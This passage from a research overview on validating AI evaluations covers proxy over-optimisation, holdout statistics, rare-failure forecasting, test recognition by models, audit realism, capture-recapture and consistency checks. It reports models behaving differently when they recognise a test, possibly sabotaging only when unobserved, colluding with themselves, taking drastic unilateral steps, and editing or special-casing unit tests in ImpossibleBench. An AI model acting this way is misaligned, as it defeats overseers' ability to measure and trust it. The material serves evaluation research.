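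For best-of-$n$, the divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, so we can convert the distance into a number of answers. The results below use the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$.

| Answers to choose from | Distance $d$ | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| about 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| about 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| about 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| about 24 million | 4 | 0 |

An evaluator who validated this proxy with up to 150 answers would have seen both scores rise together and might have recommended more optimisation. Gold scores peaked higher when the proxy was larger or trained on more labels, so a better proxy leaves some more room for optimisation. However, the gold grader was also a model and resembled the proxies more than a person does. The experiment therefore shows that the gold score can rise and then fall as optimisation continues, but a developer can't use it to work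 out where the peak lies for human judgement.

Lukas Fluri and colleagues proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024) that a learned reward can closely match the true reward on test data and still lead to high regret when a system optimises it. If the test data include every possible act, a low enough average error guarantees low regret, but the error may have to be extremely low if some acts are rare in the data. For any fixed error threshold above zero, there are test distributions under which a learned reward meets that threshold but the policy that maximises it has high regret. The usual precaution of penalising a system for moving away from its original behaviour does not remove the problem in general.

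Suppose the true rewards for flight bookings are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A learned reward is exactly right, except that it gives 1.1 to tickets on a bankrupt airline, which are worth 0. If these tickets make up one in every 1,000 test cases, the average error is 0.0011 and the correlation between the learned and true rewards is about 0.99. Hardly any measure of trust or alignment has validation results this good. Yet an assistant that maximises the learned reward will sell every customer a ticket on the bankrupt airline, which is the worst possible policy. To rule this out by average error alone, the evaluator would need an error below about 0.001, or 0.000001 if the tickets were a thousand times rarer.

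A correlation offers a different guarantee from the reward distances, because it averages over test cases and so gives little weight to acts that an optimised system may choose constantly. The remedy is to collect new labels from the optimised system's own behaviour and measure the correlation again. A few dozen bookings by the new assistant would expose the bankrupt airline, whereas thousands more by the old one might never include it.

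## Held-out audits: what a finite set of tests can establish

A few dozen new bookings would expose an assistant that always sells the bankrupt airline's tickets, but would almost certainly miss one that does so once in a million bookings. More tests help only if nobody has prepared the assistant for them. In a held-out audit, evaluators therefore withhold some tests while developers build and tune the system and the measure.

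### What evaluators can hold back

Audits usually hold out a set of prompts. Suppose a travel company picks 2,000 past booking requests at random and never uses them to train the assistant or adjust its grader. The failure rate on these requests is a fair estimate of the failure rate on other requests from the same customers. It is much weaker evidence about a new market or next year's customers.

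Evaluators can also hold back a whole kind of behaviour from training. For example, a developer might train a travel assistant not to favour sponsors, leave hidden fees out of the training, and then test whether the assistant discloses them. If it does, it apparently learned something broader than a list of forbidden acts. But hidden fees are only one kind of behaviour, and evaluators cannot draw a random sample of such behaviours because nobody has a complete list of ways to mistreat a traveller.

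Outside auditors write tests that the developer has never seen, so the developer can't tune the model to them or leave out embarrassing results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the company gave early versions to two such auditors, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the testing organisation Apollo Research. The results then depend less on the developer, but they still depend on the model, which may recognise an outside test as easily as one of the developer's.

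### Zero failures in n tests

Suppose that an assistant makes a bad booking with probability $p$, and that the tests are independent random draws from its real use. It passes one test with probability $1-p$ and all $n$ tests with probability $(1-p)^n$. After a clean record, the evaluator can reject any value of $p$ that would produce such a record less than 5 percent of the time. The highest value that survives satisfies

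$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Three hundred tests without a failure put the failure rate below 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Putting it below one in a million takes about three million such tests, and at that rate a company with ten million bookings a year could still expect up to ten bad ones. A single failure raises the limit to about $4.7/n$, so an evaluator who expects to see one should plan for 4.7 million tests to establish the same one-in-a-million limit. For withheld kinds of behaviour, the limit is too loose to be useful. Even if someone could draw five kinds at random and the assistant passed on all five, it might still fail on up to 45 percent of kinds.

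The derivation makes no assumption about how the assistant works, but it depends heavily on how the evaluator chose the tests. If some situations are up to $k$ times as common in real use as in the tests, the limit rises to $3k/n$. The tests set no limit on the failure rate in situations they never include. For example, if 1 percent of customers book by telephone and every test used the website, the assistant could fail every telephone customer no matter how many tests it passed. The tests must also be independent, so three million rewordings of one request would count for little more than one test.

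If the grader detects only half of all bad bookings, a clean record bounds the failure rate at $6/n$ rather than $3/n$. To make that correction, the evaluator has to know what share of failures the grader misses, which requires labels from another source.

Engineers of safety-critical software met this limit decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, started from a requirement for civil airliners of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. (The rule itself left out software faults.) They considered an observer with no prior opinion who watches a program run for $t_0$ hours without failing. If the failure rate is constant, the observer should expect it to survive another $t$ hours with probability

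$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

After a thousand clean hours of testing, the odds that the next thousand will also be clean are even. Reaching even odds for the next billion hours takes a billion clean hours of testing, or about 114,000 years on one machine. By the same formula, an evaluator who wants to be 95 percent sure that the next million bookings will contain no bad one needs 19 million clean tests.

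An observer can do better by starting with a strong belief that the program is reliable, but the conclusion then depends mostly on that belief. Littlewood and Strigini looked for evidence that could justify such a belief. If a development method has succeeded in all of $n$ past projects, an observer with no other information should give it a probability of $(n+1)/(n+2)$ of succeeding again. For a developer whose last five models behaved well, that probability is 6/7, or about 86 percent. This assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini had no accepted measure of similarity between programs. Arguments from earlier AI models to more capable successors have the same problem.

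Fixing a fault can also invalidate the earlier tests. A repair may introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to rule that out except another long run without failures. Developers usually repair AI models by training them further, which may change their behaviour on any input, so strictly speaking the count of passed tests goes back to zero.

### How reuse spoils a held-out set

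Developers often reuse the same held-out set after retraining a model, and each reuse makes a good result less convincing. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) illustrates part of the problem with a cartoon about jelly beans. A researcher who tests enough colours for a link with acne will eventually find a "significant" one by chance.

The zero-failure bound breaks down in the same way. Suppose 20 versions of an assistant all make bad bookings 1 percent of the time, and a developer tests each on the same 300 held-out requests. Each version has about a 5 percent chance of making no bad bookings in the test. If the versions' failures are independent, the chance that at least one version makes none is 63 percent. The developer would naturally release that version and wrongly report that its failure rate is below 1 percent.

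If the developer builds all 20 versions before testing any of them, a larger test set solves the problem. The test must then limit each version's chance of passing by luck to 0.25 percent (5 percent divided by 20), which takes about 600 requests. The number of requests needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of versions.

But developers usually design each version after seeing how the last one did. After $k$ pass-or-fail results there are $2^k$ possible histories, and each could lead to a different next version. Correcting for all of them takes about 1,700 requests for 20 rounds, and this total rises in proportion to the number of rounds. If developers also see which requests the assistant failed, there are many more possible histories. *The Generic Holdout* makes the general point that $n$ samples may support exponentially many queries fixed in advance, but only linearly many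 when each query depends on earlier answers.

In *The Reusable Holdout*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) offered a partial remedy that raises the second figure to quadratically many. Feldman (2015), in *Big Idea To Avoid Overfitting*, explains the two ideas behind it: revealing as little as possible about the held-out data and adding a little noise to the results. The analyst has access to the held-out data only through a program. When the training and held-out scores are close, the program returns the training score, and the analyst learns only that the two are close. Otherwise it returns the held-out score plus a small random number.

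This works well for average accuracy, where an error of half a percentage point is tolerable. It is less useful for rare failures, because noise that hides the result on any single request also hides the difference between no failures and one. To test for rare failures, a developer needs fresh requests for the final version, or an auditor who reports a verdict once and keeps the requests secret.

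### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A clean test record doesn't show which prompts are riskier. If one prompt has a one-in-50 chance of producing a harmful answer and another has a one-in-a-billion chance, a single answer to each will probably look fine. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore measure each test prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that it produces a given behaviour. They then extrapolate from the riskiest test prompts to the riskiest prompt in a much larger deployment.

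Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions $-\ln(-\ln Q(n))$ rises linearly with $\ln n$. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest values in the test set and extend it to larger $n$. In the invented example below, the fit to 1,000 test prompts has $-\ln Q(n)$ halving whenever $n$ grows tenfold.

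| Prompts $n$ | $-\ln Q(n)$ | Elicitation probability of the riskiest prompt | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 0.03% | test |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1.8% | test |
| 10,000 | 2 | 14% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% | forecast |

If the evaluator had collected only one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts, the chance of seeing any failure would have been about 4 percent. Yet the worst of 100,000 prompts would produce a failure more than a third of the time.

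Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of these prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 others, 86 percent of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

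Across all sizes, 72 percent of forecasts missed by at most one order of magnitude. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the other 28 percent must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The average absolute error was still below 0.02 because most of the probabilities were tiny. Underestimates, the dangerous kind of error, made up 34 percent of the forecasts, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

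These forecasts concerned the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which the researchers could calculate without generating any answers. In a smaller experiment, they sampled 100 to 500 answers per prompt and looked for any useful instructions. In that experiment, the method was right 75 percent of the time about whether the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of attempts. The researchers also forecast how often a model would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere, under system prompts that gave it various jobs and personalities. The average error was 0.05, but the model only answered multiple-choice questions and may act differently when it has real tools.

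*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* provides good evidence of predictive validity, because the researchers could check each forecast against the larger sample. However, the simulated deployment only added more prompts from the same source, at most about a thousand times as many. In real deployment, people who want harmful instructions change their prompts when the first ones fail. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also reports reliable forecasts, made from 30 percent of its 7,725 prompts and checked against the other 70 percent. The prompts consisted of 309 requests, each paraphrased 25 ways. Unless the split kept all the paraphrases of a request together, nearly every request appeared on both sides, which would make forecasting easier than it is for new customers.

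### A theorem about tests that the model can recognise

If a model can tell tests from real use, the assumption that both come from the same source fails, even when the requests are identical. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) works out what tests can establish about such a model.

A hypothesis $\theta$ is a complete account of how the model behaves, and $\Theta$ is the set of hypotheses under consideration. Each hypothesis implies a policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid h, z)$, the probability that the model takes action $a$ given a history $h$ of messages and actions and an observed signal $z$. An evaluation regime $E$ is a test procedure that can reach only a finite set of histories, $H_E$. The evaluation signal $Z(E)$ is anything the model can observe that correlates with being in the test, such as a standard safety instruction or the format of the questions. The model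 counts as evaluation-aware if its behaviour varies with this signal, whether or not it thinks about tests.

Two hypotheses are indistinguishable under $E$ if they give every possible test record $D$ the same probability. If $\theta^*$ is the true hypothesis, its indistinguishability set is

$$I(E, \theta^*) = \{\theta \in \Theta : P_\theta(D) = P_{\theta^*}(D) \text{ for every } D\}.$$

The theorem applies when the evaluator sees only the histories in $H_E$, $\Theta$ includes hypotheses in which the model responds to the signal, and two hypotheses in $\Theta$ imply the same behaviour throughout the test but different behaviour outside it. Under these conditions, no test using $E$ can tell those two hypotheses apart, however often the evaluator repeats it. This is because the probability of a test record is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's moves and the model's actions,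 averaged over the signal, and every term is the same under both hypotheses. A passed test therefore shows only that the true hypothesis belongs to a set of hypotheses, some of which may describe badly misaligned models.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated agent crossing a grid that contains deadly lava. The bridge always has visible guardrails in the tests, but only half the time in deployment. One agent always takes the safe path, and another takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. Across 100,000 test runs, the first agent failed 0.009 percent of the time and the second 0.008 percent. In deployment, the first agent's failure rate rose to 0.024 percent and the second's to 48 percent.

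In a second illustration, a small language model, Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters, gave the cautious response to every unseen prompt when the standard wording announced a test, and the other response when it announced deployment. An evaluator who saw only the test answers would have concluded that the model was consistently cautious. The change in behaviour depended on the exact wording. When Santos-Grueiro paraphrased the announcements, the model gave a valid response in only a third of 2,880 cases, and all but one of those responses were cautious, even where the paraphrase announced deployment. The demonstration shows that a language model can change its behaviour in response to such a cue, but not that this model understood what a test was or that ordinary training would produce the same behaviour by accident.

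### Does the theorem rule out too much?

The assumption about two hypotheses that differ only outside the test nearly states the conclusion, and it would defeat tests of almost anything. People are right to trust a pocket calculator that has passed a million tests, even though it might contain a switch that makes it add wrongly from 2031 onwards. Its record so far would match a sound calculator's. Anyone who admits enough hypotheses of this kind, such as Kripke's quus, can never learn anything from experience.

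Santos-Grueiro replies that a standard model learned the conditional rule easily, so a preference for simple rules doesn't exclude it. This reply is weak because the training was designed to teach that rule.

The zero-failure bound suggests a better one. The bound holds whatever rule the assistant follows, including a quus-like rule, because it relies on random sampling and not on the rule being simple. If an assistant passes three million randomly drawn bookings, the evaluator can be 95 percent confident that it fails on fewer than one in a million, however many strange hypotheses are considered. A rich set of hypotheses is therefore harmless as long as the tests are a random sample of real use. It becomes a problem when every test shares a feature that real use lacks, as when all the calculator's tests are dated before 2031.

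Evaluation awareness provides such a feature in the present. If the model can see a cue in every test and in no real booking, no test is a sample of real use, and two assistants with identical test records can differ on every real booking. More tests with the same cue won't reveal the difference. Such a switch in behaviour is more plausible in an AI model than in a calculator, because training that rewards only checked behaviour could produce it. How seriously to take the theorem therefore depends on how well models recognise tests and whether they behave differently when they do.

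### How well models recognise tests

A further result by Santos-Grueiro connects recognition to behaviour. Let $V$ be the largest possible difference between testing and deployment in the probability of any act or set of acts. Let $I(Z;R)$ be the mutual information, in natural units, between what the model observes and which of the two settings it is in. If testing and deployment are equally likely, then

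$$V \le \sqrt{2\, I(Z;R)}.$$

In the simplest case, mistaking tests for real use is as common as the reverse. If the best possible reader of the context could identify the setting correctly 55 percent of the time, the mutual information is about 0.005 and $V$ is at most 0.10. An assistant that never favours the sponsor in tests could then favour it in at most 10 percent of real bookings. At 80 percent accuracy, the limit is 62 percent. Making tests harder to recognise can therefore rule out large changes in behaviour, but it is not a practical way to rule out rare failures, because keeping $V$ below one in a million would require the best reader to be right no more than 50.00005 percent of the time.

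In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models distinguish tests from real use. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model several questions about where each one came from. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest. Successors to those models have since come out, so the current maximum is probably above 0.89.

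Li and colleagues knew where each transcript came from, so they had ground-truth labels for the sorting task, but not for awareness itself, meaning whether a model notices a test while taking it. They treat their scores as an upper bound on awareness, reasoning that a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unasked. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested. A model that pretended not to recognise tests would get a misleadingly low score.

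The wording of the question also matters. GPT-5.4 almost never said that tasks from two well-known benchmarks were meant to measure its performance, but when asked where the same transcripts came from, it nearly always said a benchmark. A set of questions that worked well for one model lowered another's score by up to 0.08. Some models' transcripts also looked more like real use than others'. Which model wrote a real transcript explained 11 percent of the variation in ratings, when it should have explained none. Li and colleagues choose questions separately for each model and adjust for the model that wrote each transcript, but both steps change comparisons between models by about as much as the differences the researchers are trying to measure.

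Probes of models' internal activations barely agree with what models write about being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, reported in the model's system card, are another reason not to assume that a model is unaware of a test because it doesn't mention one.

| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being tested, unasked | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
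| Picked out the test from a pair of conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognised a single conversation as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Opus 4.6 was the best at recognising tests, although it mentioned them least often. An evaluator who relied on those mentions would have concluded that awareness of tests had fallen by four-fifths. The Institute found no instance of the model sabotaging safety research in three working days of testing, but added that the model might do so extremely rarely, or wait until it was confident that nobody would catch it.

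Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of the model. It received one early version on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, shortly before the release in February. Preliminary tests showed no flagrant misalignment but "high levels of verbalized evaluation awareness". Apollo judged that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would have taken a long time. According to a summary that Apollo co-wrote with Anthropic, readers should not count Apollo's testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

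That was the right conclusion to draw from a model passing tests it could recognise as tests. A failure would still have been informative, because it is worrying if a model misbehaves even when it thinks someone is watching, unless it treated the scenario as a game. The two auditors' findings don't necessarily conflict, because the auditors used different scenarios, and one set may have been easier to recognise.

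### More realistic simulations

If models can recognise tests, evaluators can try to make the tests more realistic. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) examines audits in which one AI model, the auditor, invents a scenario for the model under test. The auditor writes the user messages and makes up the results when the tested model uses a tool. These invented files and emails often seem artificial enough to reveal that the scenario is a test.

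Ahlqvist and colleagues' main technique, critique refinement, has the auditor write several versions of each move. A copy of the tested model criticises them, the auditor revises them, and the copy picks the version that looks most like real use. The other technique, DISH, is for coding tasks and runs the tested model inside the software that programmers use with it, such as Claude Code. To measure realism, they showed a copy of the tested model one audit and one real transcript and asked which was more realistic. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the copy chose the audit.

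| Model tested | General audits: before | General audits: critique refinement | Coding audits: before | Coding audits: DISH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

If audit and real transcripts were indistinguishable, the audits would win half of the comparisons. After critique refinement, Opus 4.8 still chose the real transcript in 93 percent of them. In coding audits, using both techniques together gave the highest win rate for every model, but the rate for GPT-5.5 was only 9 percent. Part of the remaining difference comes from the tasks, because few real users ask a coding assistant to sabotage a competitor. Yet when the researchers matched the tasks by starting audits with the opening messages of 50 real coding sessions, the best win rate from either technique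 alone stayed below 20 percent for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8.

Realism also changed what the audits tested. As the auditor's moves became more realistic, they drifted from the assigned scenario, especially in the audits of GPT-5.5, where the score for keeping to the scenario fell from 0.88 to 0.73. Scores for worrying behaviour rose for three models and fell for GPT-5.5. In the original audits, GPT-5.5 had sometimes taken drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, after finding evidence of wrongdoing with no human to turn to. The realistic audits no longer created that situation. Sonnet 4.6, which had refused the blunt requests in the original audits, went along with more harm because the requests were now part of routine work. We can't tell from these score changes how the models behave when they believe a scenario is real, because the scenarios changed along with their realism.

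The realism score has its own validity problem. The researchers could mark every comparison as right or wrong because they knew which transcript was the audit. But they had no label for whether the model would behave in the audit as it does in real use, which is what they wanted to learn. One copy of the tested model also helped write the audits that another copy graded, so critique refinement may have removed only the clues that this model mentions when asked. Ahlqvist and colleagues say that their realism scores rest on unvalidated judgements by language models. They also accept that a model could collude with itself by giving bad advice or choosing versions that it would recognise later. They saw no sign of this but did not investigate it.

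Two other graders, models from Anthropic and OpenAI, read the audits and found that the tested models expressed suspicion less often after critique refinement. The researchers had checked this kind of grading against human labels on 65 transcripts. But the results for Opus 4.6 showed that a model can mention tests less while recognising them better.

A very high score can also mislead. In an earlier version of the experiment, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 preferred audits to real transcripts 66 percent of the time before critique refinement and 83 percent afterwards. A score near 50 percent would have been better, because a model that picks the audit 83 percent of the time separates the two kinds of transcript as well as one that picks it 17 percent of the time, but with the labels reversed. A model that can separate them could still behave differently in each.

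Evaluators could test the realism score by asking a different model, or people who know the software well, to distinguish the same audits from real transcripts. If these judges easily succeeded where the tested model failed, the audits would still contain clues that a more capable successor could find. Evaluators could also replay real users' conversations, which requires less invented material and belongs with deployment records. To validate realism as a substitute for the missing label, they would have to show that audits with scores closer to 50 percent better predict what the same model later does for real customers.

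## Adversarial tests and tests that need no answer key

Random sampling finds rare faults slowly, so evaluators also search for them deliberately. In an adversarial test, a person or another AI model tries to make the assistant misbehave, for example by offering it increasingly large commissions until it hides a fee. The tester needs a way to recognise a clearly wrong answer, but doesn't need to know the right answer to every request.

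### What a failed search is worth

If someone claims that an assistant never hides fees, one confirmed case refutes the claim. A search that finds nothing supports the claim only as far as the search was able to find hidden fees. The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It is the probability of a result if the fault exists, divided by the probability of the same result if it doesn't. Multiplying the prior odds of a fault by this ratio gives the new odds. Let $q$ be the search's power, meaning the chance that it finds the fault if there is one, and let $f$ be the chance that it reports a fault that isn't there. Then

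$$\Lambda_{\text{found}} = \frac{q}{f}, \qquad \Lambda_{\text{clean}} = \frac{1-q}{1-f}.$$

The table assumes that, before the search, there is a 50 percent chance the assistant has a fault, and that 1 percent of searches of an assistant without a fault raise a false alarm.

| Power of the search | Probability of a fault after a finding | Probability of a fault after a clean search |
|---|---|---|
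| 5% | 83% | 49% |
| 30% | 97% | 41% |
| 90% | 99% | 9% |

A confirmed fault is convincing evidence even when the search would usually have missed it, but a clean result means little unless the search is powerful. Confirmation matters because searches can raise false alarms. If they did so in 20 percent of cases where there was no fault, an unconfirmed finding from a search that detects 30 percent of real faults would be only 1.5 times as likely when the fault is present as when it is absent.

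The asymmetry is weaker for claims about rates. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares the hypothesis that a model produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts with the hypothesis that it does so once in 2,000. After 520 prompts, the likelihood ratio of the higher rate to the lower is 0.77 for a clean record and 1.54 for a single failure, so neither result is strong evidence. If the rates are 1 percent and 0.5 percent instead, Kaur calculates that a clean record is stronger evidence than a single failure. But at those rates the evaluator should expect about five failures or about three, so a single failure also favours the lower rate, with a ratio of 0.15 compared with 0.07 for a clean record. The calculation therefore doesn't show that a clean record can outweigh evidence for the higher rate.

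Kaur also shows why an attack's success rate is a poor guide to its value as a test. If an attack works on 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones, one failed attempt has a ratio of 0.11. A benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to match that in the example with rates of one in 1,000 and one in 2,000. If the attack instead works on 85 percent of safe models, the ratio rises to 0.67. Five failed attempts would bring it down to 0.13 if they were independent, but they are not independent when the assistant recognises the attacker and so behaves well all five times.

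All of this depends on $q$, which evaluators rarely know. They can measure it by planting faults and counting how many the searchers find, or estimate it from the overlap between two searches.

### Counting the failures nobody found

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, tagging and releasing them, and then checking what share of a second catch has tags. *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) explains that software engineers borrowed this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many defects an inspection had missed and decide whether to inspect again.

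Suppose that two teams search a flight assistant independently. One finds 30 kinds of failure, the other finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. The first team found 12 of the second team's 20, or 60 percent. If it also found 60 percent of all the failures there are, the total is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{30 \times 20}{12} = 50,$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the lengths of the two lists and $m$ is the number of failures on both. Together the teams have found 38 different failures, so about 12 remain. The usual formula for sampling error gives a 95 percent range for the total of roughly 38 to 61.

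If the teams have 18 failures in common, the estimate falls to about 33. Together they have then found 32, which leaves only one left to find. The range also narrows, to between 32 and 36, so the estimate appears more precise.

That is good news only if the teams worked in different ways. Suppose the assistant has 100 kinds of failure, but both teams use the same public collection of attack prompts, which can expose only 33 of them. If each team finds its failures at random among those 33, the teams should have about 18 in common (30 × 20 / 33). The formula then correctly estimates how many kinds of failure the collection can expose, but leaves out the other 67. Errors shared by AI judges inflate estimates of the judges' accuracy for the same reason.

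Failures that are easy for everyone to find also make the estimate too low. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the estimates were substantially too low. Teams that test different parts of a system cause the opposite error, which is preferable for a safety evaluator. If one team tests only the website and the other only the telephone service, they will find few of the same failures and the estimate will be too high.

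Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested whether capture-recapture could estimate how many AI agent actions were missing from every log. A separate ledger recorded all of these actions, so the true number was known. Theodoro replayed recorded agent sessions while shutting down and restarting the programs that forwarded two of the logs. A third record showed only the final state of the system, such as which orders had changed. With all three records, the 95 percent interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of integrity problems, and counting those as misses lowers the success rate from 97 to 90 percent. With only the two forwarded logs, which had lost records in the same outages, the interval contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs.

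In simulations, Theodoro also made the logs 1.2 times as likely to lose the actions that the final state could not show. The intervals then contained the true number only 19 percent of the time and were hardly any wider than before. An evaluator could not have detected the problem from the estimate itself. Theodoro concludes that people have to check the conditions by examining how the logs work. With two teams of testers, someone likewise has to check which prompts, models and ideas the teams had in common.

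It is also hard to decide whether two reports describe the same failure. One team may report that the assistant hid a baggage fee and the other that it hid a seat fee. If the evaluator counts six such pairs as matches, the number of shared failures rises from 12 to 18 and the estimate falls from 50 to 33. In Theodoro's simulations, matching records by what the action did, rather than by an exact identifier, cut the success rate from 95 to 40 percent in one of two environments. Failures of an AI assistant have no identifiers, so the evaluator has to judge which ones match. The estimate also doesn't show how serious the failures both teams missed are.

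### Checking answers against each other

Software testers call a source of right answers an oracle. In *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982), Elaine Weyuker pointed out that many programs have no practical oracle, often because people wrote them to find answers they didn't know. One of her suggestions was to compare the program with a second one written independently. Earl Barr and colleagues reviewed later work in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015). Testers can detect some faults without an oracle specific to the program. For example, a crash is almost always wrong, whatever the program is for.

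Metamorphic testing looks for faults by checking whether a program's outputs relate to each other as they should. For example, the sine of 1.234 must equal the sine of $\pi - 1.234$. If a program gives different values for the two, at least one is wrong, and a tester can tell this without knowing the correct value.

For the flight assistant, one such relation is that a price cut should never cost a flight its recommendation. Suppose that flight F has one stop and costs $600, while flight G is direct and costs $750. The assistant recommends F. The tester then lowers the price of F to $550, changes nothing else, and asks again in a new conversation. This time the assistant recommends G. Let $u$ be the value of a flight to the traveller. If both answers were right, then

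$$u(F, 600) \ge u(G, 750) \ge u(F, 550) > u(F, 600),$$

which is impossible. The tester can be sure of a mistake without knowing how much the traveller dislikes stopovers. The only assumption about intent is that the traveller prefers to pay less for the same flight.

An assistant that maximises commission could easily make this mistake. If the site earns 20 percent on F and 15 percent on G, F brings in $120 at the original price and G $112.50. After the price cut, F brings in only $110, so the assistant switches to G. A merely confused assistant could give the same two answers, so the test shows that the assistant made an error but doesn't show why.

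Violations also put a lower limit on the error rate. If the assistant breaks the relation in 80 of 1,000 separate pairs, at least 80 of its 2,000 answers (4 percent) are wrong. The test gives no upper limit, because an assistant that recommends the sponsored flight regardless of price passes every time. Catching it requires another relation, for example that moving the sponsorship from F to G should not change the recommendation. Using this relation requires more assumptions, because the site's owner may want sponsorship to count and an assistant could reasonably switch between two equally good flights.

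Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied the idea to AI models whose answers people cannot easily check. They write a check as a rule about a model $f$:

$$P(x_1, x_2, \dots) \implies Q\big(f(x_1), f(x_2), \dots\big).$$

If a relation $P$ between inputs guarantees a relation $Q$ between the right answers, the model's answers must also satisfy $Q$. One experiment tested this with Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human and rates positions from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). Chess positions without pawns were rotated or reflected, which cannot change who is winning. In 0.09 percent of 200,000 positions, the program's ratings for equivalent boards differed by more than 0.5.

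Language models did much worse. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the probability that an event would happen and, separately, that it wouldn't. In 10.9 percent of pairs, the two probabilities added up to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2. They also asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to decide on bail for 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases, the model refused bail at first but granted it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse. These models are long out of date, but some of the lessons about method still apply.

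The choice of search also affects how many inconsistencies these tests find. A model that predicted human-rights rulings hardly changed its verdicts when the researchers paraphrased a random fact of the case. When they paraphrased the fact that the model gave the most attention, half of its "no violation" verdicts flipped. With the chess program at a stronger setting, a search that gradually modified positions to increase the inconsistency found up to nine times as many of the largest discrepancies as random sampling.

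Passing one check is also weak evidence that a model will pass others. Fluri and colleagues had GPT-4 consider each question together with its opposite, which reduced large violations of the negation check from 10.9 to 2.9 percent, but large disagreements between paraphrases rose from 12.5 to 17.3 percent. They consider this only slight evidence, but it fits with what Africa and Mani found, that training for consistency can leave a fault in place or make it worse. A metamorphic test is most informative when the developer hasn't trained the model to pass it.

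### Tasks that only a breach can complete

Testers can also build a task that no honest solution can pass. For instance, they could ask the flight assistant for a direct flight under $300 that lands before noon, on a day when there isn't one. The assistant should say so. If it reports booking one, it has broken a condition or made something up.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) did this with programming. It takes two existing benchmarks that use automatic tests to check a model's code, and changes the tests so that they contradict the written description of the task. In the "one-off" version, a test might expect 3 where the description implies 2. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require both answers. The model is instructed not to modify the tests, and to stop and report any that are flawed. A model that passes has therefore got round its instructions, for example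 by editing the tests or by writing code that recognises them and returns whatever they expect.

An AI model wrote the altered tests, so some were faulty. For the benchmark based on SWE-bench, which uses real software projects, Zhong and colleagues ran the known correct solution and an empty one against every altered task. Both should fail, so they removed the 8.8 percent of one-off tasks and 3.4 percent of conflicting tasks where either passed, leaving 349 tasks in each version. They could not run this check on the 103 shorter puzzles from LiveCodeBench, which has no standard solutions.

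GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the one-off tasks based on SWE-bench and 54 percent of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9 percent of the one-off puzzles. Small changes to the set-up made a large difference to the results.

| Change | Model and tasks | Cheating rate before | Cheating rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions in place of loose ones | GPT-5, conflicting puzzles | 92% | 1% |
| Permission to stop and call for a human | GPT-5, conflicting SWE-bench tasks | 54% | 9% |
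| Permission to stop and call for a human | o3, conflicting SWE-bench tasks | 49% | 12% |

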